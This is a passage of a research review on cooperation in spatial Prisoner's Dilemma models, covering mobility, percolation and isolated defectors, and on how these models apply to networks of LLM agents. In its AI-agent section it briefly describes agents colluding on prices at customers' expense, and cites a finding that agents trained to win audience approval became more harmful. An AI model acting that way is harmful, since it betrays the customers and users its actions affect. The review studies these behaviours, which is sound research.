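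The defector's descendants spread outwards in a thin ring and left behind a sparse mixture of cooperators and defectors. Over 5,000 generations, the population fluctuated around 82,000 cooperators and 24,000 defectors. Without defectors, there would have been about 336,000 cooperators. When individuals could reproduce at every time step instead of only at the end of their lives, the number of defectors fell to an average of about 15,000, and they formed broken-up swirls that followed the growing clusters of cooperators.

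A single defector can therefore start a lasting population of defectors among moving cooperators. The broken-up swirls suggest that the defectors may not have needed a spanning cluster, but Burgess and colleagues did not measure percolation. Because this model uses reproduction instead of imitation, defectors can also change the size of the population. When the temptation was very high, they reduced the number of cooperators so far that they died out themselves, and the remaining cooperators recovered. Under imitation, an exploited cooperator turns into another defector and the population stays the same size, so the two models can't be compared directly.

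### How much does movement matter?

Random movement has opposing effects on cooperation. *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008) describes how movement helps defectors by breaking up clusters of cooperators and bringing each player into contact with more of the population. But movement can also help cooperators escape defectors, and it reduces competition for local resources.

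Meloni, Buscarino and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players*, studied the model that Vainstein and colleagues later extended. The game and the copying rule were the same, but the players were points that could pass through one another. If the players moved at all, the strategies no longer coexisted, and every run ended with only cooperators or only defectors, sometimes after long periods in which little changed.

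Which strategy won depended on how fast the players moved. With 1,000 players and a temptation to defect of T = 1.1, cooperators took over in every run when players moved slowly. The chance of this fell as speed increased, reaching zero when players moved about 5% of the interaction radius per step. Above about 10%, cooperators never survived, whatever the value of T. Meloni and colleagues explain that fast players meet mostly new partners at each step, as in a well-mixed population.

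These runs also complicate the claim that cooperation needs a percolating contact graph. Slow-moving cooperators took over even though players had about 4.1 neighbours on average, somewhat below the 4.5 needed for percolation. A population of 1,000 may still percolate by chance at some moments. Movement can also connect groups over time, because a player may leave one group and join another even if no chain of contacts ever links the two. A strategy can spread further among moving players than the contact graph at any one moment would allow.

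*Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation* (Gelimson, Cremer and Frey, 2013) found that movement undermined cooperation in its model. Players filled every site of a lattice and moved by swapping places with a neighbour. Each player's fitness depended on its average payoff from its encounters since birth, and it replaced neighbours with the opposite strategy at a rate that rose with its fitness. Without movement, cooperators on a two-dimensional lattice won if the cost of cooperating was below about 16.3% of the benefit. More frequent swaps lowered this limit sharply because they mixed defectors into the clusters of cooperators.

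Gelimson and colleagues warn that even small amounts of movement are harmful, but this depends on what counts as small. At half a swap per lifetime, the limit was still about 16.1%, almost the same as without movement. Cooperation was in danger when players swapped places a couple of times or more per lifetime. They argue that microbes often move faster than this, so spatial structure alone probably can't explain microbial cooperation. One strategy always took over in their model, with or without movement, so there was no coexistence in which to look for percolating defectors.

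In at least one model, swapping places helps cooperation. In *Diffusion and pattern formation in spatial games* (2024), Champagne-Ruel, Zakaib-Bernier and Charbonneau simulated players who met each neighbour 2,000 times in a row and sometimes made mistakes. Some always cooperated, some always defected, and some played tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move. Swaps produced large-scale patterns that let cooperation survive at error rates where it would otherwise have failed. But tit-for-tat players can retaliate, so this result doesn't carry over to a population where everyone either always cooperates or always defects.

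Movement can also favour cooperation on networks without geometry. In *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026), each node holds a population instead of a single player. When the strategies spread between nodes at different rates, an even mixture became unstable and cooperation concentrated at the better-connected nodes. This happened even on a random network of 1,000 nodes, where nodes differ only modestly in how many links they have. This mechanism could not operate in the 2014 model because its players all moved at the same speed.

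Vainstein and colleagues also ran their model with players who never moved, at an area fraction of 0.28, to isolate the effect of movement. Slow movement increased the average share of cooperators only when the interaction radius was small. At larger radii, moving and immobile populations had the same average, because small steps hardly changed a player's large neighbourhood. Faster movement reduced cooperation and eventually ended it. *Random Diffusion and Cooperation in Continuous Two-Dimensional Space* (2014) reports that the benefit of movement also depends on the copying rule. Movement at constant speed could help cooperation when players copied their most successful neighbour, but it did no better than a fixed network when the chance of copying depended on the difference in payoffs.

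Speed helps reconcile these results with those of Gelimson and colleagues. In the main runs of the 2014 study, an unobstructed player needed about 10,000 steps to drift one interaction radius and could copy a neighbour at each step, so clusters had plenty of time to recover from losing a member. But slow movement relative to copying does not always preserve cooperation. In the simulations by Meloni and colleagues, cooperation failed at a speed where a player still needed about 400 steps to drift that far.

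Cooperation in the 2014 model therefore does not depend on movement, at least when players have many neighbours, but the percolation condition for defectors may. For immobile players, Vainstein and colleagues report the share of cooperators but not whether the defectors percolated, so their results don't show whether isolated defectors would also die out if everyone kept the same neighbours.

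## Do isolated defectors also die out on fixed lattices and networks?

Isolated defectors do not always die out on fixed lattices and networks. In several models with fixed neighbours, small groups of defectors survive indefinitely among cooperators, either by wandering through the population or by staying in place. In others, a single defector grows into a cluster that spans the lattice. The claim by Vainstein and colleagues that isolated groups of defectors eventually die out therefore does not hold for every spatial Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether a group dies out depends largely on whether a cooperator next to it can earn more than the defectors it touches.

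### Groups that wander

Szabó and Tőke simulated square lattices with up to a million players, who imitated one random neighbour at a time with some noise. Each player had four neighbours and also played a game with itself, as in Nowak and May's original version. The self-game adds 1 to a cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's.

Cooperators took over when T was low and defectors when it was high. Between these two thresholds, both strategies persisted. Just above the lower threshold, the defectors formed small, separate "gangs" that moved about at random. The payoffs explain how, for T below 4/3:

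1. A lone defector exploits four cooperators and earns 4T. Each of these cooperators earns 4, of which 3 comes from its other neighbours and 1 from itself. The defector earns more, so one of the cooperators soon copies it.
2. The two defectors now have three cooperating neighbours each, so they earn 3T. The cooperators next to them still earn 4.
3. Because 3T is less than 4, one of the two defectors soon copies a cooperator. A lone defector remains, and the cycle starts again.

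If the original defector is the one that switches, the remaining defector is one site further on. Over many cycles, the group takes a random walk across the lattice.

Without noise, a lone defector would never disappear, because it always earns more than its neighbours. With noise, it occasionally copies one of them anyway. The imitation formula gives the probability that a lone defector's next change is to disappear rather than to gain a partner:

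1 / (1 + exp[(4T − 4)/K])

In Szabó and Tőke's model, a lone defector earns more than its cooperating neighbors, but noise can still make it copy one of them. When it compares payoffs with a neighbor, the chance of this is about one in 7,000 at a temptation payoff of T = 1.222 and a noise level of K = 0.1, the values in one of their snapshots. At T = 1.27 and K = 0.5, the chance is about 10%. Noise can also make a group of defectors split in two, and groups that meet can merge. Defectors persist in the population if splitting makes up for the groups that are lost.

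At K = 0.5, the lower threshold for T was about 1.27 and the upper one about 1.66. Below 1.27, every arrangement of defectors died out, whether or not it was connected. Just above 1.27, the share of defectors rose from zero as (T − 1.27)^β, with β about 0.62. At the upper threshold, the share of cooperators fell to zero with an exponent of about 0.59. Both exponents are consistent with directed percolation, whose exponent in two dimensions is about 0.58.

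At K = 0.1, the simulations did not show this pattern at the lower threshold. Szabó and Tőke attribute this to the rates of wandering, splitting and disappearing, which vary steeply with T when there is little noise. For example, raising T from 1.20 to 1.25 reduces a lone defector's chance of disappearing by a factor of about seven at K = 0.1, but only about 1.4 at K = 0.5.

Szabó and Tőke did not check whether any cluster of defectors spanned the lattice, but they found that the share of defectors falls continuously to zero. This makes a spanning cluster unlikely near the threshold but doesn't rule it out, because a thin strand could cross a 400 by 400 lattice with only 400 defectors, or 0.25% of the players. The snapshot is better evidence against a spanning cluster, since it shows small groups of defectors scattered among cooperators and no strands.

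The geometry of the lattice supports this reading. When only the four nearest sites count as neighbours, a chain of defectors cannot cross a chain of cooperators, so if cooperators span the lattice in both directions, defectors can't span it in either. In the mobile-agent model, the links between neighbours could cross, so both strategies could span the population at once.

### What changes without the self-game?

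The wandering groups depend on the self-game. Without it, the cooperators next to a pair of defectors earn 3 instead of 4, while the defectors earn more, 3T. The pair then does not shrink, and a third player soon joins it.

If the three defectors are in a row, the middle one has only two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, while the cooperators beside it earn 3. If T is below 3/2, the middle defector can therefore switch to cooperating, which leaves two lone defectors with a cooperator between them. Three defectors in an L shape can split in the same way. So isolated groups can multiply even if nobody copies a lower earner.

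This fits the simulations without the self-game that Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki ran in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*. For T above 1, they report only two long-run outcomes, coexistence and a population made up entirely of defectors. With the self-game, there had also been a range in which cooperators took over.

Szabó and colleagues also found that cooperators on the square lattice died out at any temptation T above 1 as the noise went to zero. They tolerated the highest temptation at a noise level K of about 0.32. On the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that share corners, cooperators survived without noise up to T = 3/2. The researchers suggest that the difference depends on whether overlapping triangles of contacts connect across the whole system. This condition concerns percolation of the contact graph rather than of defectors,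 and it applies to the survival of cooperators.

### Groups that stay in place

Defectors can also last without moving. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, analyses a single defector among cooperators when every player has eight neighbours, all players simultaneously copy the best scorer, and no player plays against itself.

| Temptation T | What becomes of a lone defector |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | It grows into a block of nine, shrinks back to one, and repeats |
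| 6/5 to 7/5 | It grows into a block of nine, shrinks to a cross of five and then to one, and repeats |
| 7/5 to 8/5 | It grows into a block of nine, which never changes |
| Above 8/5 | It grows into a block of nine, then 25, and keeps expanding |

Of the nine defectors in the block, those at the corners earn the most, 5T. The cooperators that affect the next step earn 6, 7 or 8, so the outcome changes where 5T passes each of these numbers. At any T below 8/5, the defectors stay within a three-by-three square but never die out.

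Szabó and Tőke describe similar groups on the four-neighbour lattice with the self-game. If players copy the best scorer without randomness, isolated groups of defectors can stay in fixed positions for T below 4/3. Above 5/4, their size changes in a regular cycle. Nothing moves or removes these groups, so the number that remain depends on how the population started.

Nowak's pictures of randomly started populations show how the connections between defectors change with T. At T = 1.10, there are separate lines of defectors and a few lone defectors that pulse. The lines begin to join at 1.24, and at 1.35 they form a pulsing network. At 1.55, a motionless network of defectors runs through a population that is still mostly cooperators. Defectors survive at all these values, but at the lowest ones they are in separate pieces.

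These patterns do not require all players to update together. *The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating* (2016) proves that a lone defector gains one partner and the pair then stays as it is, on an infinite four-neighbour grid where players take turns copying the best scorer nearby and T is only just above 1. Each defector in the pair earns 3T, more than the 3 that the adjacent cooperators earn, so neither defector switches. Each adjacent cooperator has a neighbour further out who earns 4, which is more than 3T, so it doesn't switch either. The same arithmetic works for any T below 4/3.

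Empty sites can protect defectors too. In *Anomalous behavior of Replicator dynamics for the Prisoner's Dilemma on diluted lattices* (Leivas, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2024), players copied only higher earners, much as in the mobile-agent study. They did not move, and some sites of the four-neighbour lattice were empty.

A cooperator next to a defector earns only 1 if it has one cooperating neighbour and its other neighbouring sites are empty or hold defectors. The defector earns at least T, which is more than 1, so it never copies that cooperator. Leivas and colleagues found that such arrangements freeze parts of the lattice. When 75% of the sites were occupied and T was between 1.01 and 1.05, at least 20% of the players kept their original strategy throughout the simulation. With noisy imitation at K = 0.1, almost every player changed strategy at some point.

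The frozen patterns broke up when the researchers added noise or the self-game. In one test, a player that did not switch under the normal rule still had an 8% chance of switching. Cooperation then peaked at a density near the percolation threshold of 59%, down from about 85%.

Vainstein worked on both this study and the 2014 one, and the later paper describes the need for defectors to percolate as a finding from off-lattice models. The two studies used similar copying rules, so the frozen defectors suggest that movement matters for the 2014 result. A defector with the right neighbours can survive forever if nobody moves, but movement changes its neighbours, so it may eventually meet a cooperator who earns more.

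Movement also reconnects groups that have lost contact with the rest of the population. On a fixed lattice with many empty sites, some groups of players have no outside contacts. Leivas and colleagues found that under noisy imitation at T = 1.01, 66% of such groups with 3 to 100 players ended with only defectors, and the rest with only cooperators. At T = 1.06, 83% ended with only defectors. Cooperators did much better in larger groups when T was low, and at T = 1.01 they took over 98% of the groups with more than 100 players. An isolated group with only defectors stays that way because it has no cooperators to copy.

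### Groups that merge until one is left

Isolated defectors can also persist on networks without geometry. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, studied a public goods game on random regular graphs, in which every player has the same number of neighbours, k, but the links are otherwise random. Each player's payoff came from a single group of itself and its k neighbours, in which each cooperator contributed 1 and the pool grew by a factor of r.

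Takiguchi and Nemoto found small wandering groups of defectors when there was no noise and r was greater than k + 1. With k = 4 and r = 6, for example, the payoffs are as follows:

| Defectors in the group | Each defector earns | Each cooperator next to them earns |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Two | 3.6 | 3.8 |

A lone defector earns more than its neighbours, so one of them copies it. The two defectors then earn less than the cooperators around them, and one switches back. The group alternates between one and two members as it moves through the network, a motion that Takiguchi and Nemoto compare to an inchworm's.

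When two groups meet, they can merge and shrink back to one or two defectors, so the number of groups keeps falling. In simulations with up to 100,000 players, the share of defectors fell in inverse proportion to time. On a finite network, this continues until one group is left, which takes time proportional to the number of players. The last group has nothing to merge with and, without noise, never disappears. On an infinite network, some groups never meet, so many survive.

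This result falls outside the usual dilemma because, when r is greater than k + 1, a player who contributes 1 gets more than 1 back from that contribution, whatever the others do. In the example, the lone defector earns 4.8 and would earn 5 by contributing, so a myopic player would contribute. An imitator keeps defecting because it compares its payoff with the 3.8 its neighbours earn, not with what it would earn by switching.

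The small groups would not behave this way in a Prisoner's Dilemma on the same network. Takiguchi and Nemoto also give equations for a version in which a cooperator loses 1 per neighbour and gives each neighbour a benefit of r. In that version, each defector in an isolated pair earns r(k − 1), while a cooperator next to it earns r(k − 1) − k. The defectors always earn more, so the pair doesn't shrink back to one.

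A few remaining defectors are also easy to overlook. In another version of the public goods game, each player took part in its neighbours' groups as well as its own. With k = 4 and no noise, Takiguchi and Nemoto found the same wandering groups of defectors for r between 6.25 and about 8.33, a range that an earlier study had classified as full cooperation. Above 8.33, even a lone defector could not survive.

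In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs* describes clusters of cooperators that grow into the surrounding defectors until the remaining defectors are so isolated that they become "indestructible" and stop the advance. Isolation protects them because each has many cooperators to exploit and few defectors to share them with.

### When one defector's descendants span the lattice

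The closest parallel to the 2014 result is in the four-neighbour model of Yang and colleagues, where a net grew from a single defector when T was between 4/3 and 3/2. On a 99 by 99 lattice, the net had spread across the population by time step 1,000.

The same model also contains isolated defectors that last. The payoffs show how the outcome for a lone defector changes with T:

| Temptation T | What can become of a lone defector | Does it lead to a spanning cluster of defectors? |
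|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | A pair that never changes | No |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | A growing net | Yes |
| 3/2 to 2 | A compact block that never changes | No, if defectors are rare enough |
| Above 2 | Defectors take over | Yes |

Above 4/3, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns more than any cooperator, so the cooperators next to it copy it. The cluster of defectors can stop growing once each has at most two cooperating neighbours, as in a two-by-two block. Each defector in the block earns 2T, and each cooperator next to it earns 3. For T between 3/2 and 2, 2T is between 3 and 4, so the defectors keep defecting, while the cooperators next to them copy the cooperators further out, who earn 4. Below 3/2, 2T is less than 3, so members of the block revert to cooperation. This gives the remaining defectors more cooperating neighbours and lets growth resume.

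Yang and colleagues' results for cooperators agree with this. When T was below 4/3 or between 3/2 and 2, cooperators formed a giant cluster if enough of the players started as cooperators. On a four-neighbour lattice, a giant cluster of cooperators leaves no room for a spanning cluster of defectors. The remaining defectors must therefore be in separate groups, which can last as the frozen pairs and blocks do.

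The net between 4/3 and 3/2 is consistent with defectors either percolating or dying out, but it shows only that they can grow until they percolate. Yang and colleagues did not break up the net to see whether the pieces would survive.

*Percolation in spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2015) found that on a triangular lattice, where each site has six neighbours, cooperators always percolated and defectors did not when the temptation to defect (T) was low. At intermediate T, whether each strategy percolated depended on the starting mix of strategies, and at high T defectors always percolated. The study found six such regimes on the triangular lattice, three on the square lattice and two on the hexagonal one, so the temptation at which defectors percolate depends on the lattice.

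That study also reaches a different conclusion from Yang and colleagues about the type of percolation. Physicists classify these transitions by the exponents that describe behaviour near the threshold. Li and colleagues note that these exponents do not depend on the type of lattice.

One of the exponents describes how quickly the largest cluster's share of the population shrinks at the threshold as the lattice grows. For T below 4/3, Yang and colleagues measured about 0.051, close to the 0.052 expected for sites filled at random. For T between 3/2 and 2, they measured about 0.082 and assigned this case to a different class, invasion percolation with trapping, which models one fluid displacing another and cutting off pockets of it. When the lattice grows from 10,000 to 2.56 million players, the largest cluster's share falls by about 25% with the first exponent and about 37% with the second.

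The 2015 study assigned all the transitions it observed to the random class. *Cooperation percolation in spatial evolutionary games* (2019) found that the giant cluster of cooperators emerges gradually on square lattices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. On random graphs, the cluster could also jump abruptly from small to very large. This disagreement about how spanning clusters form doesn't affect the evidence that small groups of defectors can persist without one.

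### When can a cooperator replace a lone defector?

None of these studies gives a common condition for the survival of isolated defectors, but a simple one follows from the payoffs. Suppose players add up their payoffs, don't play themselves and copy only higher earners. A lone defector with k_D neighbours, all of them cooperators, earns T × k_D. A cooperator next to it with k_C neighbours earns at most k_C − 1, because one of its neighbours is the defector. The defector can copy this cooperator only if

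k_C − 1 > T × k_D

This is impossible if both have the same number of neighbours, because T is greater than 1. So without noise, a lone defector on a square lattice or a random regular graph cannot be replaced, however small the temptation. Including the self-game would raise the left side to k_C, which is still not enough.

The condition can hold when players have different numbers of neighbours.

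| Neighbours of the lone defector | Neighbours the cooperator needs if T = 1.1 | Neighbours the cooperator needs if T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 13 | 17 |
| 50 | 57 | 77 |

A defector with a single link is easy to replace, because its only neighbour needs just two other cooperating neighbours to do so. A defector at a hub with 50 links is much safer, because few networks would connect it to a neighbour with even more links. This difference could matter among AI agents if routing gives some of them far more partners than others.

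A defecting hub loses this protection if its neighbours copy it. At T = 1.5, a defector with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 75. If 47 of them start to defect, it earns only 4.5, and a cooperator with five cooperating neighbours can replace it. *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999) describes the same effect on lattices.

In the mobile-agent model, players could also have different numbers of neighbours, and these numbers changed as they moved. At T = 1.1, a lone defector with nine neighbours earns 9.9, while a cooperator next to it with 11 neighbours can earn 10. The defector can then copy the cooperator, which it could never do if both had 11 neighbours. This may help explain why isolated defectors died out in that model but survive on regular lattices. Vainstein and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a lone defector might also spread before it met a cooperator who earned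 more.

The condition applies to a single defector, and larger groups are sometimes easier to eliminate. If all players on a four-neighbour lattice copy the best scorer at once and T is below 3/2, each defector in an isolated two-by-two block earns 2T, less than the 3 earned by each cooperator beside it, so the whole block disappears in one step. A lone defector survives under the same rule. If players update one at a time, a group has to shrink to a single defector before it can vanish, and the condition then determines whether that last defector can be replaced.

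How players calculate payoffs also matters. If they compare average payoffs per neighbour instead of totals, a lone defector earns T, while a cooperator next to it earns at most (k_C − 1)/k_C, which is less than 1. Without noise, no cooperator can then replace the defector on any network, even if the defector has only one neighbour, which would be a disadvantage if players compared totals.

Noise removes this absolute protection, and stronger noise makes a lone defector more likely to switch to cooperation. On a four-neighbour lattice without the self-game, with summed payoffs and T = 1.1, a lone defector earns 4.4 and each of its neighbours earns 3. When the defector compares itself with one of them, the probability that it switches is less than one in a million at noise level K = 0.1 and about 6% at K = 0.5.

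## Do AI agents copy more successful neighbours, as the models assume?

No published experiment appears to show AI agents in a network copying the neighbours who earn more. The agents tested so far respond mainly to their partners' actions, their own earlier choices and the wording of their instructions. The people who run agents do something closer to imitation when they switch to set-ups that perform well, but they can copy from anyone, not only from those whose agents interact with theirs.

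The agents in these experiments are programs built on large language models. Outside the laboratory, such agents negotiate, buy, write code or answer customers for a person or company, called the operator.

### What each part of the model would be

| Part of the model | In the spatial models | Possible counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Player | One site or one moving disk | One running agent, or the operator who configures it |
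| Neighbours | Players within reach | Agents it negotiates, trades or shares work with |
| Payoff | Points from all its games | Revenue, completed tasks or user ratings, less running costs |
| Strategy | Always cooperate or always defect | Conduct that results from the model, its instructions and its code |
| Copying | Taking over a neighbour's strategy | Adopting the model or instructions of a better performer |
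| Extinction | The last player with a strategy switches | Nobody runs agents that behave that way any more |

The hardest choice is whether to treat the agent or its operator as the player. An agent can change its behaviour between messages, but it usually can't see a neighbour's instructions, let alone adopt them. An operator can adopt someone else's set-up if that person shares it. But one operator may run many agents in different parts of the contact graph, and they would all switch together, whereas each site on a lattice switches separately.

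Lattice players also know exactly what their neighbours earned and did. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that users of AI assistants can tell one another only which model they use, what general instruction they gave it and roughly how satisfied they are. They can't pass on the assistant's exact strategy because they usually don't know it.

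A strategy that died out among AI agents could return more easily than in the models. An operator can reuse an old instruction, and an agent that has cooperated for a hundred rounds can still defect in the next. The absorbing states of the lattice models therefore have no clear counterpart in networks of AI agents.

### When cooperation works against the operator

In the spatial models, more cooperation means higher payoffs for the population. But the people affected by AI agents' choices may not be the players. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that an agent acts for someone with particular interests. Being generous to the other agent can mean failing that person. For example, a contract negotiator shouldn't split the difference if its client could get a better deal, and an agent with access to a bank account shouldn't give money away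 without permission.

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. If several sellers' agents keep their prices high, they are cooperators in the game among sellers, and an agent that undercuts them is a defector. Customers would want the defector to survive. A durable cluster of cooperators could therefore be a working team or a cartel, and whether it is desirable depends on which game the agents are playing and who is harmed.

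### Four ways an agent's conduct can change

| What happens | Which agents change together | Closest rule in the spatial models |
|---|---|---|
| An agent responds to its context | Only that agent | Myopic updating, or a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat |
| A user or operator switches to a set-up that performs better | One agent, or all of that operator's agents | Imitation |
| A developer or operator retrains a model | All agents that run the retrained model | None |
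| A provider updates a model that many agents share | Agents throughout the network | None |

Only replacement by users or operators closely resembles imitation. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, describe this process as operators trying different instructions, dropping those that do badly and copying those that do well. To match the lattice models closely, operators would also have to copy mainly from operators whose agents interact with their own, which a company choosing a model from a public ranking does not do.

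An agent that responds to its context doesn't need to copy anyone. It may work out which action gives the higher payoff, or treat others as they treated it. In Wang and colleagues' control, where players worked out their own best reply, the population's connectedness had no special effect on cooperation. This is evidence against percolation mattering for AI agents that choose the same way.

Retraining uses records of what earned a high reward, possibly from thousands of agents at once, and can produce behaviour that no agent in the network has shown before. It can also change more than the trainer intended. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Batu El and James Zou, who found that agents trained to compete for an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully.

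A shared update could create defectors all over a network without defection spreading between neighbours. Suppose the agents form a random network with an average of four links each, and an update turns those that run one model into defectors. If these agents are scattered at random, they form a giant cluster once they exceed 25% of the population, the ordinary percolation threshold for such a network, whatever their neighbours' payoffs. An operator can delay the change by staying with a fixed version, where the provider offers one. Anthropic, for example, states that the model behind the name Claude Sonnet 4.6 will stay the same for its lifetime.

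Agents can copy each other directly if they can read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents write programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a second game. After each of ten matches, the agents saw the opponent's program and could rewrite their own. All of them used Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025. Some imitated the opponent's program, most often those told to earn as much as possible without deceiving anyone. But those agents wrote countermeasures more often than they imitated. Because each game had only two players, the experiment can't show whether a strategy would spread through a network.

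### How people played on two networks

The closest test of AI agents in a networked Prisoner's Dilemma repeats an experiment first run on people. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 people on a 25 by 25 lattice, where each had four neighbours, and another 604 on a heterogeneous network, where each had between 2 and 16.

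In each round, a participant made one choice that applied to all neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 units per neighbour, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and the other outcomes paid nothing. These payoffs give the simplified game with T = 10/7, or about 1.43. Participants then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned, with earnings adjusted for differences in the number of neighbours.

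Imitation models had led researchers to expect more cooperation on the heterogeneous network. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalyses the data, reports that cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this to how people made their choices. Participants were more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round and if they had done so themselves. The researchers conclude that people looked at their neighbours' actions, not their payoffs. This behaviour is known as "moody conditional cooperation", because a person's own last move affects how they respond to others.

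A companion model in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) supports the explanation. It replaces imitators with a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. Cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population, so without imitation, clusters gave cooperators no advantage.

There is also evidence that people imitate to some extent. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, ran the game with 144 participants on lattices of only 16 players. In some sessions, participants saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and in the others they saw only the actions. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both kinds of session. But participants who could see earnings tended to copy a more successful neighbour, and the tendency was stronger when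 the difference in earnings was larger.

Seeing the earnings also seemed to make people slightly less cooperative, lowering the odds of cooperating by about 28% in a regression. That analysis treats every decision as a separate observation, although each person made about 50, so it probably overstates how certain the effect is. Grujić and Lenaerts found no significant difference when they compared how often each person cooperated overall. People may therefore imitate and still produce none of the network effects the models predict, if imitation is only one influence among several.

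### The same experiment with language models

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, replaced the participants with language models and kept the same networks, payoffs and instructions. They labelled the two choices "green" and "brown" so that the agents would be less likely to recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round's prompt listed every neighbour's last choice and adjusted payoff, so the agents had the information to copy a higher earner.

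The researchers first compared nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the lattice. Four were Llama 3.1 models from 2024, two of them modified to weaken their alignment training. The others were two DeepSeek models from late 2023, a small SmolLM model, and Llama 4 and Qwen3, both from April 2025. The newest were more than a year old when the study appeared in June 2026. Cooperation differed widely between the nine models and was highest with Qwen3.

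Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for most of the remaining tests. They also ran a control in which every agent received new neighbours each round, as in the human experiment.

| Network | Cooperation among people | Cooperation among Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Heterogeneous network, same neighbours throughout | 40.5% | 31.4% |
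| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Heterogeneous network, new neighbours each round | 32.2% | 36.1% |

With fixed neighbours, the type of network made almost no difference to how much the agents cooperated, just as it had made little difference to people. Keeping the same neighbours had no consistent effect on the agents either: they cooperated about five percentage points more with fixed neighbours on the lattice and about five points less on the heterogeneous network. People cooperated about eight points more with fixed neighbours on both networks, so lasting contacts may have mattered to them, though the averages alone don't show why.

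The similarity between people and agents is limited. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 because its average resembled the human one, so the match in averages is weak evidence that it behaves like a person. On the lattice, cooperation rates also varied much less among agents than among people, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17.

Agents differed from people most in their decision rules. The researchers measured how likely an agent was to cooperate, given its own last move and the share of its neighbours who had cooperated. On the lattice, this probability differed from that of people in the same situation by an average of 39 percentage points for agents that had just cooperated and 22 points for agents that had just defected. For agents that had just defected, it also changed in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated. When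 the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, the average differences shrank but did not disappear.

This analysis doesn't test imitation directly, because it relates an agent's choice to how many neighbours cooperated, not to which of them earned more. The simulation recorded every choice and payoff, so researchers could still check whether agents were more likely to switch strategies after seeing a neighbour with the other strategy earn more. Until someone does, the absence of a network effect is only indirect evidence against imitation.

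The results also give little reason to think that defection depended on a connected cluster of defectors. On the lattice, the agents defected about 71% of the time. Defectors scattered at random at that density would usually span the lattice anyway, because the percolation threshold is about 59%. When each agent received new neighbours every round, so that no group of defectors could stay together, the share of defections rose to 76%.

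It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents that interact with one another, because the prompt described each agent's neighbours as human. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this wording substantially affected behaviour.

### A smaller experiment in which the network mattered

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, did find differences between networks. The simulation's 50 agents used a small 2024 model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and each was given one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Cooperation was highest on a regular network in which every agent had four neighbours, and it fell as Qiu replaced more of the links with random ones. Cooperation was intermediate on a network with a few highly connected hubs. The order was the same in runs of 30, 50 and 100 rounds.

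Qiu suggests that the random links are shortcuts that let agents exploit groups of cooperators. That would fit the lattice models, in which compact clusters protect cooperators. But the agents in this experiment remembered their history with each neighbour and could treat each one differently, so they could punish a defector without harming their other neighbours. Neither the lattice players nor the agents of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues could do this.

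The personalities had a large effect of their own. In games between two agents, "thinking" types cooperated 22% of the time and "feeling" types 76%. Qiu raised the cooperation rate of the whole network from 28% to 67% by changing the personalities of the hubs, which made up about 10% of the population. Part of this increase arises because hubs play many games, so their own choices weigh heavily in the average. The rest could come from neighbours reciprocating. Neither explanation requires agents to copy a successful neighbour, and the personalities stayed fixed throughout.

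The two studies differ in the model, the number of agents, the payoffs and what the agents could remember, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. With 50 agents, random variation between networks could also be considerable. Qiu repeated the tests with other models, larger networks and different random seeds, and reports that the findings held. The result of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues is more relevant to percolation because their agents played the simplified game with one action for all neighbours.

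### Experiments that copy successful set-ups

Other researchers have built imitation into the experiment. They let agents play, then use the payoffs to decide which strategies spread.

In an early study from 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which they decided how much to give one another. After each generation, the more successful half survived and passed on advice to new agents. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. As Pilgrim and colleagues explain, the design can't show whether selection caused these changes. New agents wrote new strategies, so a model might drift towards cooperation through rewriting alone.

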